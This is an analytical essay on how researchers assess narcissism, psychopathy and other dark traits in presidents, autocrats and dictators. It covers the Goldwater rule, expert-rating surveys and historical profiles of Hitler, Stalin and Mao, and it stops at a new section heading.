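A before-and-after comparison needs a control group because people change with age. A manager of 45 may be more self-assured than she was at 30 whether or not she was promoted. The best control group would be rivals who narrowly missed the same promotion, but disappointment may change them too. If the winners became 0.2 standard deviations more trusting and the losers 0.2 less, the gap of 0.4 would be twice the effect of promotion. The Finnish elections in which candidates narrowly beat others from their own party would suit such a study, if researchers could test both groups' personality again.

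In 2009, David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson made a much bolder claim. After studying American presidents and British prime ministers, they proposed that long-serving leaders can develop a "hubris syndrome" in office, which tends to fade once they lose power. According to Berger and colleagues' summary of the criteria, such leaders see the world as an arena for power and glory, trust their own judgment too much, despise advice and are preoccupied with their image. They also identify with their country so closely that they no longer distinguish its interests from their own.

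Several of these signs are also signs of narcissism. Showing that office caused them would require good evidence that the leader lacked them beforehand, which is hard to get from people who were trying to win elections. A candidate who despises advice has every reason to listen politely until the election is over, so if he stops listening afterwards, his character may not have changed. Berger and colleagues cite work that treats hubris as a latent trait that power triggers, which is closer to saying that power reveals character than that it creates a new condition.

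Success could also produce the same signs without any disorder. A prime minister who has won three elections against her advisers' warnings has some reason to trust herself over them, and may keep doing so after circumstances change. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare such leaders with others who served as long and stayed modest, and with people of the same age who never held office. Case histories cannot provide that comparison, especially when their authors know which leaders failed.

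### People born to rule

Hereditary monarchs are useful for studying what power does to people because they held real power for decades and were usually chosen by order of birth rather than ambition. *History's Masters*, by the economists Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer, estimates how the ability of European monarchs affected their states. This was possible because succession took little account of ability, and generations of marriage between relatives had made some rulers less able than others. States did better under more able monarchs, which is evidence that a ruler's personal qualities matter a great deal. However, the evidence concerns intelligence more than callousness, and it does not show how ruling changed the rulers.

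Absolute power does not corrupt everyone who inherits it to the same degree. Ivan the Terrible became ruler of Moscow at the age of three and later had thousands of his subjects killed. His son Feodor, who inherited the same throne in 1584, was mild, devout and happy to let others govern.

But the same pair shows why heirs are an imperfect control. Ivan grew up as sovereign among noble families who fought over him, and had lost both parents by the age of eight. Feodor grew up as a younger son and became heir only because Ivan killed Feodor's elder brother. Their different childhoods could explain the contrast just as well as different responses to power could. Courtiers may also flatter a crown prince and excuse his faults, starting in infancy.

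Heirs are not a random sample of people. Their ancestors often took the throne by force, and personality is partly inherited, so heirs may have inherited some of the ruthlessness that won it. Some princes also had to compete. In the Ottoman Empire, sultans' sons for a long time fought one another for the succession, and the winner commonly had his brothers killed. Many monarchs lived in fear of such rivals, so their lives are no test of the claim that fully secure power improves its holder.

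Comparing monarchs with their own brothers and sisters would remove some of these problems, because siblings share ancestors and much of their upbringing. Unexpected heirs would be the most informative. George VI, for example, became king of the United Kingdom at forty, in 1936, only because his elder brother abdicated. Few people had expected him to reign. But such cases are rare, and we often know too little about the siblings who stayed out of power to make the comparison, because chroniclers wrote far more about kings.

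## Judging leaders from a distance and the Goldwater rule

Heads of state almost never take personality tests, so nearly all research on their dark traits relies on ratings by people who have never examined them. These raters can compare leaders' public conduct fairly consistently, but their own politics affect their scores. Under the Goldwater rule, the American Psychiatric Association has since 1973 considered it unethical for its members to give professional opinions on public figures they haven't examined.

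### Why leaders go untested

Presidents have little to gain from a personality test, since rivals or foreign governments could use a bad result against them. According to the University of Amsterdam (2020), measuring national leaders' personalities directly is "virtually impossible".

Smith, Hachen and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates*, found 40 studies of dark traits in real politicians since 2002. Outsiders rated the politicians in 32 studies, while politicians described themselves in only seven, which mostly covered local councillors and candidates in German state elections. Five of the seven came from one German research group, which uses a six-item questionnaire. Answers were stable among 106 people who stood in both Berlin's 2021 election and its 2023 rerun, but candidates could also produce stable answers by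 consistently presenting themselves in a good light.

The 40 studies are also less independent than they seem. Fifteen reuse expert ratings from one of two collections, the first covering American presidents and the second covering election candidates around the world. Donald Trump is a named subject in twelve of the 40.

### Profiles and word counts

In a psychobiography, a clinician studies everything available about a person and writes an account of what drives them. In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, obtained one of Adolf Hitler. The psychoanalyst Walter Langer and his team read Hitler's writings, interviewed people who had known him and used Freudian theory to link his childhood to his politics. They called him a "neurotic psychopath". Langer thought Hitler would most likely kill himself, as he later did.

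One correct forecast, that Hitler would kill himself, is weak evidence for the method, especially as he had already threatened to do so. Other parts of the profile, such as its claims about his sexual habits, rested on hearsay. A psychobiography also produces a story instead of scores, so nobody can calculate how well two raters agree. To test the method properly, two teams would have to profile the same leader separately and make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong.

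The political scientist Margaret Hermann developed a more systematic method, Leadership Trait Analysis, which counts words to score seven traits, including need for power, self-confidence and distrust of others. Researchers use a leader's spontaneous answers to interviewers, because speechwriters draft most prepared speeches. Coders, or more often now a computer program, do the counting. For self-confidence, they calculate the percentage of uses of "I", "me" and "my" that present the leader as starting something, having authority or receiving praise. A leader who uses 200 such words, 90 of them in this way, scores 45%. Researchers then compare the score with the average for other leaders.

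A program gives the same text the same score every time, so rater agreement is not a problem. Accuracy is harder to establish, because a leader may sound confident on purpose and translators may change the words that the program counts. The program also scores only seven traits, and callousness is not one of them.

Some language studies measure reputation instead of personality. Smith's team reviewed one that analysed tweets about Barack Obama and Mitt Romney before the 2012 election. Romney generally came across as more Machiavellian, but the impression of each man changed after prominent events, far faster than personality changes.

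### Ratings by acquaintances, experts and historians

Researchers can also give a personality questionnaire to people who know the leader. Among ordinary people, acquaintances' ratings on the three dark traits correlate with self-ratings at .41 to .47. When the two disagree, the acquaintance may be right. Oltmanns et al. (2022) studied people who had worked at the World Trade Center disaster site and found that informants' reports of their personality were more closely related to objective measures of health than self-reports were.

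Good informants on a dictator are hard to find. Ministers who depend on his favour may be afraid to answer honestly, and exiles who can answer freely may have good reason to hate him. When Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal profiled Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il, their informants were academics and people with personal experience of the leader's rule.

Expert surveys replace acquaintances with specialists in a country's politics. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros used more than 1,800 experts to rate 157 leaders who had competed in 81 elections, or about 22 experts per election. Each expert filled in short questionnaires on the Big Five and the dark triad, and the researchers averaged the answers. If any two experts' ratings correlate *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* experts is

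k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If experts' ratings correlate at .3, the average of four ratings has a reliability of .63 and the average of 22 has a reliability of .90. But if all 22 experts have read the same hostile newspapers, their average will be highly consistent and still wrong.

For leaders who are long dead, researchers score historical records. The psychologist Dean Simonton collected descriptions of American presidents from biographies and removed identifying details before anyone rated them. This makes raters less likely to be influenced by how a presidency turned out, although they may still recognise a famous president, and the biographers knew the outcome. The study of presidents' boldness did not hide the presidents' identities from its raters.

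Mark Haviland and two colleagues compared descriptions of 42 leaders with experts' picture of a typical psychopath. The average match was −.14 for 29 respected leaders and .21 for 13 controversial ones. This difference may mean the method works, but it may also mean that raters describe people they disapprove of as more psychopathic. The study cannot separate these explanations.

### How far politics moves the scores

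To measure political bias among experts, researchers would need to compare how left-wing and right-wing experts rate the same leader. The clearest evidence so far comes from voters.

In surveys of Americans between 2018 and 2020, strong Democrats rated Trump's Machiavellianism 6.50 on average, while strong Republicans rated it 3.80. If experts were as partisan as these respondents, a panel with equal numbers from each side would average 5.15, and one with four Democrats for every Republican would average 5.96. Recruiting more experts in the same proportions would not reduce this bias.

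Voters agreed more on other measures. In another survey that Smith and colleagues describe, 219 voters rated Trump on a clinical questionnaire after the 2016 election. Hillary Clinton's voters placed him at the 99th percentile for both sadistic and narcissistic personality disorder. His own voters placed him at the 98th percentile for sadistic and the 94th for narcissistic personality disorder. Percentiles understate differences at the extremes. On a bell curve, the two groups' ratings are about 0.3 standard deviations apart for sadism and 0.8 for narcissism.

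If experts are about as biased as these voters, bias alone could produce a difference of half a standard deviation between leaders of opposing parties, but a difference of two standard deviations would be hard to explain that way. Experts may well be less biased. American academic psychologists mostly lean left, yet ten personality psychologists who rated both candidates in 2016 gave Clinton as well as Trump low marks for honesty and humility.

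### The *Fact* magazine poll

Psychiatrists' dispute about judging leaders began in July 1964, when the Republican Party nominated Senator Barry Goldwater for president. Ralph Ginzburg, the publisher of *Fact* magazine, and his managing editor, Warren Boroson, decided to devote an issue to Goldwater's mind. Before starting any research, Boroson wrote to a union leader that the article would trace Goldwater's belligerence to doubts about his masculinity, according to Judge Waterman's opinion in *Goldwater v. Ginzburg* (1969).

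*Fact* then asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Goldwater was psychologically fit to be president. In its letter, the magazine asked about his "public temper-tantrums" and stated that he had had two nervous breakdowns. Goldwater and his doctor denied that he had had a breakdown in any medical sense. About a fifth of the psychiatrists, 2,417, replied. Of these, 1,189 called him unfit, 657 called him fit and 571 said they did not know enough. Those who called him unfit made up about half of those who replied and fewer than one in ten of those asked.

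The psychiatrists drew opposite conclusions from the same public record. Time's *The Couch & the Stump* quotes one who saw "the megalomania of a paranoid personality" and another who saw "a very mature person".

Politics probably influenced the psychiatrists' answers. A medical newspaper had found that psychiatrists preferred Goldwater's opponent, Lyndon Johnson, by ten to one, while about two-thirds of doctors in general preferred Goldwater. But party loyalty did not decide every answer. If the 1,846 who gave a verdict also favoured Johnson by ten to one, only about 168 of them supported Goldwater, so at least 489 of the 657 who called him fit must have preferred Johnson.

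Ginzburg edited all the replies he published. He cut favourable remarks, merged letters and added sentences of his own. He also concluded that Goldwater was paranoid, based on two college courses in psychology and some reading.

Goldwater sued for libel in September 1965. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendants knew their statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. The jury awarded him $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court (1970) let the award stand, although the defendants argued that it penalised free speech.

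The case supports silence less than its name suggests, because it was decided on malice, not on whether psychiatrists may judge people they have not met. Waterman even wrote that knowing about a candidate's mental stability was "crucial" to voters, since presidents control nuclear weapons.

### What the rule forbids, and to whom

The American Psychiatric Association had protested to *Fact* before publication that a psychiatrist's evaluation requires a thorough clinical examination. In 1973 the association added the Goldwater rule to its ethics code as Section 7.3. Members may share their knowledge of psychiatric issues in general, but it is unethical "to offer a professional opinion" on someone without an examination and proper authorisation, according to the section as quoted by MDedge, a medical news site.

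Commentators disagree about how much the rule originally covered. Martin-Joy (2015) writes in *Goldwater v. Ginzburg* that it banned only diagnoses at first and that the association later widened it to any professional opinion. But the Psychiatric News article *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever* says that the 1973 text never mentioned diagnosis.

The clearest change came in March 2017, two months after Trump first took office. The American Psychiatric Association's press release *APA Reaffirms Support for Goldwater Rule* (2017) announced an opinion from its ethics committee. The committee counted any comment on a person's emotions, behaviour or speech as a professional opinion if it drew on psychiatric training. A member who said that a president's speech suggested mania would therefore break the rule even without making a diagnosis. Critics accused the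 association of widening the rule improperly, although the wording of Section 7.3 stayed the same.

The committee had been more permissive about "historical figures" in 2008, when it accepted profiles of them in peer-reviewed scholarship if they improved public or government understanding and gave no clinical diagnosis. It did not define "historical figure".

The rule binds only the association's members, because it is part of a private body's ethics code, not a law. It doesn't cover psychiatrists who have never joined or have resigned, historians, journalists, or the political scientists who answer expert surveys. Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* (2017) reports that the psychoanalysts' own association would consider a public diagnosis by a member unprofessional but not a breach of ethics.

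The position is less clear for psychologists. *The Goldwater Rule* (Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam, 2017) states that they have no comparable rule, but MDedge's *The cost of conflation* points out that the American Psychological Association also requires assessments to rest on an adequate examination. The association's code is looser than the psychiatrists' rule because it allows exceptions when an examination is impractical, as long as psychologists explain how its absence limits their conclusions.

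### What an examination would add

Defenders of the rule argue that a psychiatrist who hasn't examined someone cannot rule out other causes of their behaviour. A politician may slur his words because of a stroke, a sleeping pill or lack of sleep. He may also be performing. At a rally in November 2026, Trump described his digressions as a deliberate technique called "the weave", but film of a rally can't show whether they were intentional.

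Lilienfeld and colleagues reply that psychiatrists overrate the interview, and *The role of psychiatrists in the age of Trump* (Lilienfeld, 2017) summarises the evidence. Interviewers usually fail to notice when people are managing the impression they make. Reports from people who know someone well are often more valid than that person's own account, and adding an interview to plentiful behavioural evidence sometimes makes a judgment worse. This matters particularly for dark traits, because manipulative people have the motive and the practice to charm an interviewer. A politician's decades of speeches, lawsuits and dealings with staff are harder to fake.

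This is a good reason not to require an interview, but it is weaker support for judgments based on television. The informants in such research are mostly friends, relatives and colleagues who see a person off duty, whereas a psychiatrist watching a president sees a public role that advisers helped design. The evidence best supports an intermediate method, in which raters draw on testimony from many people who have worked with the leader, including some who still like him.

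### Consent, stigma and the cost of silence

Even an accurate opinion can harm its subject. Goldwater testified that after the *Fact* issue he no longer knew why strangers smiled at him in the street. He wondered whether they thought he was homosexual, at a time when psychiatrists officially classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Michael Dukakis, the Democratic candidate in 1988, also supports the rule.

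Diagnosing a disliked politician can harm other people too. If commentators treat "mentally ill" as a synonym for "unfit", someone with well-controlled depression may decide not to stand for office, or not to see a doctor. Patients who see psychiatrists diagnosing strangers on television may also trust psychiatrists less.

But silence can also do harm when a leader commands an army. In 1990 Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who had profiled leaders for the CIA, published a profile of Saddam Hussein because he believed misunderstandings of him were guiding American policy and could get people killed. He argued that withholding it would have been unethical. According to Post, the association accepted his work as ethical, but it never wrote an exception into the rule.

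Post and others call this a "duty to warn". In American law, however, that phrase usually refers to a therapist's duty when a patient threatens someone, and a psychiatrist who judges a president from a distance is not treating him. Lilienfeld and colleagues propose a milder "duty to inform", under which experts would speak in select cases and with appropriate caveats. The value of informing the public also depends on whether anyone changes their mind. Lilienfeld doubted that *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump*, a 2017 book by 27 psychiatrists and other experts, would persuade readers who liked Trump or were undecided. He wanted the association to retire the rule, but he thought experts should usually stay quiet.

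### Trump's two presidencies

By May 2017, the association's members were divided over the rule. At its annual meeting, Post called it "a masterpiece of contradictions," while Paul Appelbaum, a former president of the association, defended it (*Session on Goldwater Rule Elicits Diverse Reactions From Participants*, Psychiatric News, 2017).

The dispute grew sharper in Trump's second term. On 30 April 2026, 36 physicians and other mental health experts declared him "mentally unfit" and called for his lawful removal. IPPNW, an international physicians' group that opposes nuclear weapons, published the full text on its blog as *Medical Experts Declare President Trump Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that none of them had examined Trump and said a formal diagnosis was not their role. They relied on his public behaviour, such as rambling speech, threats of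 violence and 150 social media posts in one night.

The statement gives no diagnosis, but it still breaks the rule as the ethics committee read it in 2017, because the signatories explicitly offered a professional opinion. At least one of them listed himself as a distinguished fellow of the association. MindSite News' *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office* (2026) reports that the signatories thought the danger justified setting the norm aside temporarily. Some doctors outside the United States were more cautious. A week earlier, BMJ Group (2026) had publicised an article in which two of them, Nicholl and Greenhalgh, urged colleagues to show humility and separate clinical judgment from public commentary.

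The White House responded with a medical examination, and in a memorandum of 29 May Trump's physician reported normal neurological findings and a score of 30 out of 30 on a short cognitive test. These results are evidence against obvious dementia, though a perfect score on a screening test cannot exclude every disorder. The test does not measure narcissism or callousness. The report is also not independent, because the physician works for Trump.

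IBTimes UK's *Psychiatrist Claims Trump Needs 'Hospital-Level Care' Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that psychiatrist Bandy Lee, who also signed the April statement, scored Trump 36 out of 40 on the Psychopathy Checklist in 2024, above the usual cut-off of 30. She used public information and accounts from other people, and she is a longtime critic of Trump. The score would be more convincing if raters with different politics had independently scored the same file and reached similar totals.

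### Rating a trait and diagnosing a disorder

A researcher rates a trait by placing someone on a scale relative to other people. A clinician diagnosing a personality disorder must also establish that the pattern is lasting, affects many parts of life, causes distress or impairment, and is not better explained by a drug or illness. A leader could be more narcissistic than 99% of people without having a disorder if his narcissism had brought him wealth and office and caused him no distress.

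Political allegiance may affect judgments of impairment more than any other part of an assessment. In a survey of 238 voters after the 2016 election, Clinton's and Trump's supporters broadly agreed on Trump's personality, and both groups rated him high on narcissism and psychopathy. They differed more over whether his personality made him worse at the job. Clinton voters thought it had been moderately helpful in the campaign but an impairment in the presidency, and their average rating of its usefulness fell from 4.28 to 2.86. Among Trump voters, the rating fell only from 4.98 to 4.53.

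Clinicians also explain the same conduct in different ways. In October 2026 the psychologist Vincent Greenwood attributed Trump's impulsiveness to psychopathy, as IBTimes UK's *Clinical Psychologist Argues Donald Trump Is So 'Dangerous'* reports. Weeks later Henry Abraham, another signatory of the April statement, told a journalist that Trump's grandiosity, angry outbursts and rambling were consistent with dementia, or possibly a mood disorder (IBTimes UK's *Psychiatrist Claims Donald Trump Exhibits Signs of Evolving Dementia and Psychiatric Illness* (2026)). Dementia gets worse over time, so old speeches would be a poor guide to his present condition, whereas someone who is a psychopath at 80 would probably have been recognisable as one at 30.

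The psychiatrist Allen Frances, who helped write the official criteria for narcissistic personality disorder, thinks the debate should focus on Trump's behaviour rather than diagnosis. Lilienfeld objects that a valid diagnosis adds information, for example that people with the disorder tend to make a good first impression that fades. But Paulhus found the same pattern without diagnosing anyone, so a trait rating would support the same prediction.

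## What ratings and biographies show about presidents and autocrats

Political scientists rate autocratic politicians as more narcissistic, callous and manipulative than other candidates. Experts on American presidents rate them as more narcissistic than ordinary people. Biographers describe some dictators as men who enjoyed other people's pain. But nearly all of these judges already knew what the leader had done with power, so their judgments are better evidence of leaders' reputations than of what kind of person rises to power.

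### Fourteen strongmen

Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, compared 14 right-wing leaders whom they classed as autocratic with 143 other politicians. The 14 included Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump. All 157 had competed in national elections between June 2016 and July 2019. After each election, the researchers emailed scholars who study elections or political communication, and about a fifth replied. An average of 6.3 experts rated each leader from 0 to 4 on two items per trait, such as "tends to be callous or insensitive".

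| Trait | Autocrats | Others | Gap (SD) | Gap from right-wing others (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 1.18 | 0.75 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Agreeableness | 1.17 | 1.79 | −0.88 | not reported |
| Emotional stability | 1.60 | 2.26 | −0.83 | −0.56 |
| Extraversion | 2.74 | 2.37 | 0.52 | not reported |
| Conscientiousness | 2.44 | 2.68 | −0.38 | not reported |
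| Openness | 1.93 | 1.97 | −0.06 | not reported |

The gaps in the last two columns are recalculated from the published test statistics. Nai and Toros report smaller gaps, such as 0.67 for psychopathy, because their formula assumes two groups of equal size. A gap of 1.18 standard deviations would put about 88% of the autocrats above the other candidates' average. The last three differences in the table could be due to chance. Chance could also explain the gaps between autocrats and right-wing politicians in Machiavellianism and emotional stability, though this is less plausible.

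Of the 157 candidates, Trump scored highest on narcissism and lowest on conscientiousness. Removing him would lower the autocrats' average for narcissism only from 3.39 to 3.35, so he does not account for the result by himself. Emmanuel Macron also scored above 3.5 on narcissism, so a high score does not show that someone is an autocrat. Across all the candidates, narcissism had the highest average of the eight traits. However, in a Danish study that Nai and Toros cite, politicians described themselves as more honest and humble than voters did.

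### Who counts as an autocrat

Nai and Toros chose the 14 themselves, based on press descriptions. For Modi, they cite a newspaper article about his appearance on a television survival programme, whose headline called him "India's strongman PM". They say the group shares a combative style, a habit of threatening opponents and bad relations with the media. A politician who behaves like this will probably also score high on callousness and low on agreeableness, so part of the finding follows from how they chose the group.

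The experts never saw the label "autocrat" and were never asked who deserved it. This is weak protection against bias, because they follow politics for a living and knew Putin's reputation as well as any journalist. A better test would classify leaders by acts that have little to do with manner, such as postponing elections or replacing judges. Leaders who did these things would then count as autocrats even if they were soft-spoken, and rudeness alone would not be enough.

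The comparison also doesn't separate autocracy from success in winning power. All 14 autocrats had held national power, whereas the other group includes many losing candidates. That group also includes far-right leaders such as Marine Le Pen and Geert Wilders, whom Nai and Toros left out of the 14 because they had not won power nationally.

The experts also leaned slightly to the left, which complicates the comparison. When Nai and Toros compared the autocrats only with other right-wing politicians, the gap in psychopathy shrank from 0.90 points to 0.50, so nearly half of the original gap was a difference between the right and everyone else. Rater bias may explain some of that difference, but perhaps not all. In a survey of 1,632 German state election candidates that Smith and colleagues review, candidates further to the right also described themselves in darker terms, as did younger and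 more ideologically extreme candidates.

The experts probably weren't judging eight separate traits. A single dimension accounts for 53% of the variation in their ratings, with agreeable, conscientious and stable leaders at one end and leaders high in all three dark traits at the other. That dimension looks a lot like a general opinion of whether someone is a good or a bad person. Nai, Martínez i Coma and Maier (2019) used the same series of surveys in *Donald Trump, Populism, and the Age of Extremes* and stated plainly that they were measuring candidates' reputations, not their actual psychology. In their data, Trump stood out even from 21 other populists.

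The surveys leave out rulers who never face a contested vote, because they cover only countries with competitive elections. That excludes China, North Korea and Venezuela. A man who rises through an army or a ruling party has to satisfy a few hundred colleagues and may never need to charm a crowd, so he could be much less outgoing than these 14, and either more or less callous. Several of the 14 had also been in office for a long time. Putin had led Russia for about eighteen years by its 2018 election, and the experts' ratings can't separate his personality in 1999 from the effects of those years in power.

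### A narrow base

Research on other politicians does little to fill these gaps. Of the 40 studies that Smith and colleagues found, half cover only the United States and eight cover Germany, Britain or the Netherlands. The other twelve cover several countries, but at least seven use Nai's expert surveys. More than three-quarters of the 40 appeared after Trump's victory in 2016. Only three focus on dictators, and the same small group of psychologists wrote all three. Any flaw in Nai's surveys would therefore affect most of what we know about dark traits in politicians outside a few Western democracies.

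### Narcissism in American presidents

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism*, Watts, Smith and colleagues (2013) reused expert ratings of 42 presidents that had earlier linked boldness to slightly better performance. They estimated grandiose narcissism from the experts' ratings of traits such as assertiveness and lack of modesty. Lyndon Johnson scored highest, followed by Theodore Roosevelt and Andrew Jackson, and Millard Fillmore scored lowest.

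The presidents averaged 0.78 standard deviations above ordinary people in grandiose narcissism but were no higher in the insecure kind. The 0.78 gap is very close to the 0.79 that the selection formula gives for a correlation of .16 and one place per million people, but the comparison is rough because Watts and colleagues seem to have measured the gap against the spread among presidents instead of in the population. As with psychopathy, the presidents' sex and their harsher raters may also exaggerate the gap.

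More narcissistic presidents ranked slightly higher in historians' polls of greatness (a correlation of about .16) and were better at persuading the public and setting an agenda. They also behaved less ethically (a correlation of about .34), for example by abusing their position or tolerating misconduct by subordinates. The same experts rated both personality and ethics, which probably inflates the correlation between them.

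Nearly all the benefits of narcissism disappeared after adjustment for extraversion, and the harms disappeared after adjustment for agreeableness. Narcissism in presidents thus looks like a combination of extraversion, which helps, and disagreeableness, which does damage. Extraversion also explained most of narcissists' advantage in student groups and workplaces.

Narcissism seems to have helped presidents win office more than keep it. More narcissistic presidents were more likely to have won the popular vote (about .20), but no more likely to win re-election. Among presidents who served one term or less, the more narcissistic were more likely to have lost a bid for another. The popular-vote result may depend on very few cases, because only four of these men won an election while losing the popular vote, and three of them (John Quincy Adams, Rutherford Hayes and Benjamin Harrison) scored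 below the presidential average for narcissism.

Later presidents were also more narcissistic than earlier ones. Extraversion accounts for that trend too, perhaps because radio and television favour showmen. However, experts may notice narcissism more easily in presidents they have seen on film.

Two studies by Harden, which Smith and colleagues summarise, link narcissism to war. Among 19 presidents from William McKinley to George W. Bush, the three most narcissistic (Theodore Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon) started about half of the disputes with other states, and wars lasted longer under narcissistic presidents. Three presidents out of 19 would start about a sixth of the disputes if personality and circumstances made no difference. But the experts who rated Johnson and Nixon knew about Vietnam, which may have influenced their ratings, and any president would have found that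 war hard to end.

### Whether voters reward dark traits

Dark traits may win votes even if most people say they dislike them. In an analysis of 122 candidates in 55 elections, Nai found that each extra point of expert-rated psychopathy was associated with a 6% larger share of the vote. Narcissism gave some advantage to right-wing candidates, and Machiavellianism had no clear effect. The summary by Smith and colleagues doesn't make clear whether the 6% is in percentage points. If it is, a candidate who would otherwise get 30% would get 36%, enough to change the result of many elections. If not, the candidate would get about 32%, which would matter only in close ones. The experts also already knew who had won when they rated the candidates.

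Surveys of voters seem to contradict Nai's finding. Americans who saw Hillary Clinton or Trump as more narcissistic were less willing to vote for that candidate, and a later survey found the same pattern for the whole dark triad in Trump and Joe Biden. In another survey, of 1,064 voters, those who saw dark traits in Trump or Biden liked him less, even after adjustment for party. However, people readily attribute bad traits to politicians they already oppose, so the dislike may have come before the rating.

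Nai avoided this problem in a later study by having experts rate 49 candidates and asking voters only how much they liked them. Voters with strong populist attitudes were more attracted to the darker candidates. In a survey of 456 Americans before the 2020 election, seeing Trump as narcissistic raised support for him among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats. Dark traits therefore probably win a candidate some voters and lose others, and the net effect depends on who is voting.

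### Dictators described by informants

Coolidge and Segal profiled dictators using a standard questionnaire on personality disorders. Five academic experts on Adolf Hitler rated him, and 11 former Iraqis who knew Saddam Hussein well rated Saddam. *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?* (Coolidge and Segal, 2009) compared both men with the North Korean leader, whom a single South Korean psychiatrist had rated.

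On a scale where the average person scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10, Hitler scored 76 for sadistic personality disorder, and Saddam and Kim both scored 81. All three scored between 74 and 77 for narcissistic personality disorder. Scientific American's *The Psychology of Dictatorship* reports a correlation of .67 between the profiles of Kim and Saddam but only .20 between those of Kim and Hitler. But comparing only the rank order of each man's disorders gives a correlation of .76 for both pairs.

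When a personality profile relies on one informant, nobody can check whether another would have agreed. *Kim Jong-il* (2006), a paper on his strategy and psychology, notes that people who had met him disagreed about his basic character. Even an accurate profile of Kim would reveal little about who wins power, because he inherited the leadership from his father.

Trump's own voters placed him at the 98th percentile for sadism on a short form of the same questionnaire. If scores follow a bell curve, that is a T-score of about 71, half a standard deviation below Hitler's. Yet Trump has done nothing comparable to Hitler's crimes, so either raters use the extreme answers too freely or scores this high are a poor guide to how much harm a leader will do.

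### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were all extremely narcissistic, psychopathic and sadistic. They base this on particular acts instead of scores. Stalin turned on old friends, gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners and ordered their relatives to watch. Mao liked to watch torture. After a group of men tried to kill Hitler in 1944, he had their hanging filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film again and again.

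Acts like these are stronger evidence than a questionnaire, because some of them brought the dictator little practical benefit. Killing a rival may be prudent even for a man who takes no pleasure in it, but watching a film of the death repeatedly serves no practical purpose. The sources vary in reliability, though. Speer had good reason after the war to make himself look different from Hitler. For Mao's cruelty, Althaus and Baumann rely partly on a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that many historians of China consider one-sided.

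They also concede that historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who caused great harm, and overlook it in those who did more good. Opinions recorded before the worst crimes avoid this problem, but they are mixed. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Harry Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements. But in January 1923 Lenin called Stalin too rude and asked the party to remove him as general secretary. Lenin had worked with Stalin for years, whereas Truman knew him from a two-week conference, which fits the finding that dark traits become easier to see on longer acquaintance. Lenin had also just quarrelled with Stalin, which may have made his opinion harsher.

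In 1907 Stalin helped to organise a robbery in Tiflis in which dozens of people are thought to have died. This suggests he was ruthless long before he ruled. But it is an anecdote about one man, and there are no personality tests from the time to show whether he was more callous than fellow revolutionaries who never rose to power.

Even if all three portraits are accurate, the choice of cases limits what we can learn from them. Psychological profilers have mostly chosen notorious subjects. *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* lists Jerrold Post's subjects, who included Saddam Hussein, Muammar Gaddafi, Slobodan Milošević and Osama bin Laden. Suppose that 60 of 100 dictators are exceptionally cruel, and that cruelty has no effect on which three of the 100 commit mass murder. There is still about a one in five chance that all three will be exceptionally cruel, and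 their biographers would naturally blame the murders on their cruelty. To find out whether cruelty mattered, researchers would have to study the other 97 as well.

### Ideology and institutions

Althaus and Baumann accept that fanatical ideologies have plausibly affected history much more than leaders' personalities, but they argue that the two are connected. In surveys, people with dark traits are more likely to support political violence and extremist movements, and a malevolent leader can make an existing doctrine worse. Althaus and Baumann also point out that Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm.

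Stalin's death in March 1953 is the best test of how much one ruler matters, because the party, its doctrine and the secret police all stayed in place. Within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Removing one man evidently made a large difference. But Lavrenty Beria, who proposed the amnesty, had run the secret police during some of its mass executions. He was competing to succeed Stalin and needed support, so the amnesty probably reflected his interests rather than a change in his character.

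Many political scientists put more weight on a ruler's incentives than on personality. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that a dictator depends on a small group of generals or party bosses, and survives by rewarding them at everyone else's expense. On this view, a purge of the officer corps may show only that the ruler fears a coup. Iraq had at least four coups between 1958 and 1968, so any president who followed had reason to distrust his generals.

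Data on 109 dictatorships from 1985 to 1996 give this view some support, because torture was slightly worse where several parties were legal. This pattern makes more sense if governments that allow some dissent use torture to stop it going further than if torture mainly satisfies the ruler's own cruelty, since one would expect the cruellest rulers to ban opposition. But the difference was only about 0.3 standard deviations, so personality could still matter a lot. Fear of a coup also can't explain why Stalin or Mao let millions of peasants die, since those peasants could never have staged one.

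Personality and institutions probably both contributed to the famine during China's Great Leap Forward. Local officials who were afraid to disappoint their superiors overstated their harvests, and the state then took grain that peasants needed to survive. This could happen without anyone enjoying the suffering. But when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and the policy continued. A leader who could tolerate criticism might have stopped much sooner, and a free press or an independent parliament would have made the country less dependent on its leader's tolerance.

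The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, whom Althaus and Baumann cite, measured how much individual rulers matter by studying leaders who died in office from accidents or illness. The timing of such deaths is mostly random. Economic growth changed after autocrats died, but not clearly after democratic leaders did. So who rules matters more where the ruler faces few constraints, although a change in growth doesn't show which of the ruler's traits were responsible.

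### Rulers who gave up power

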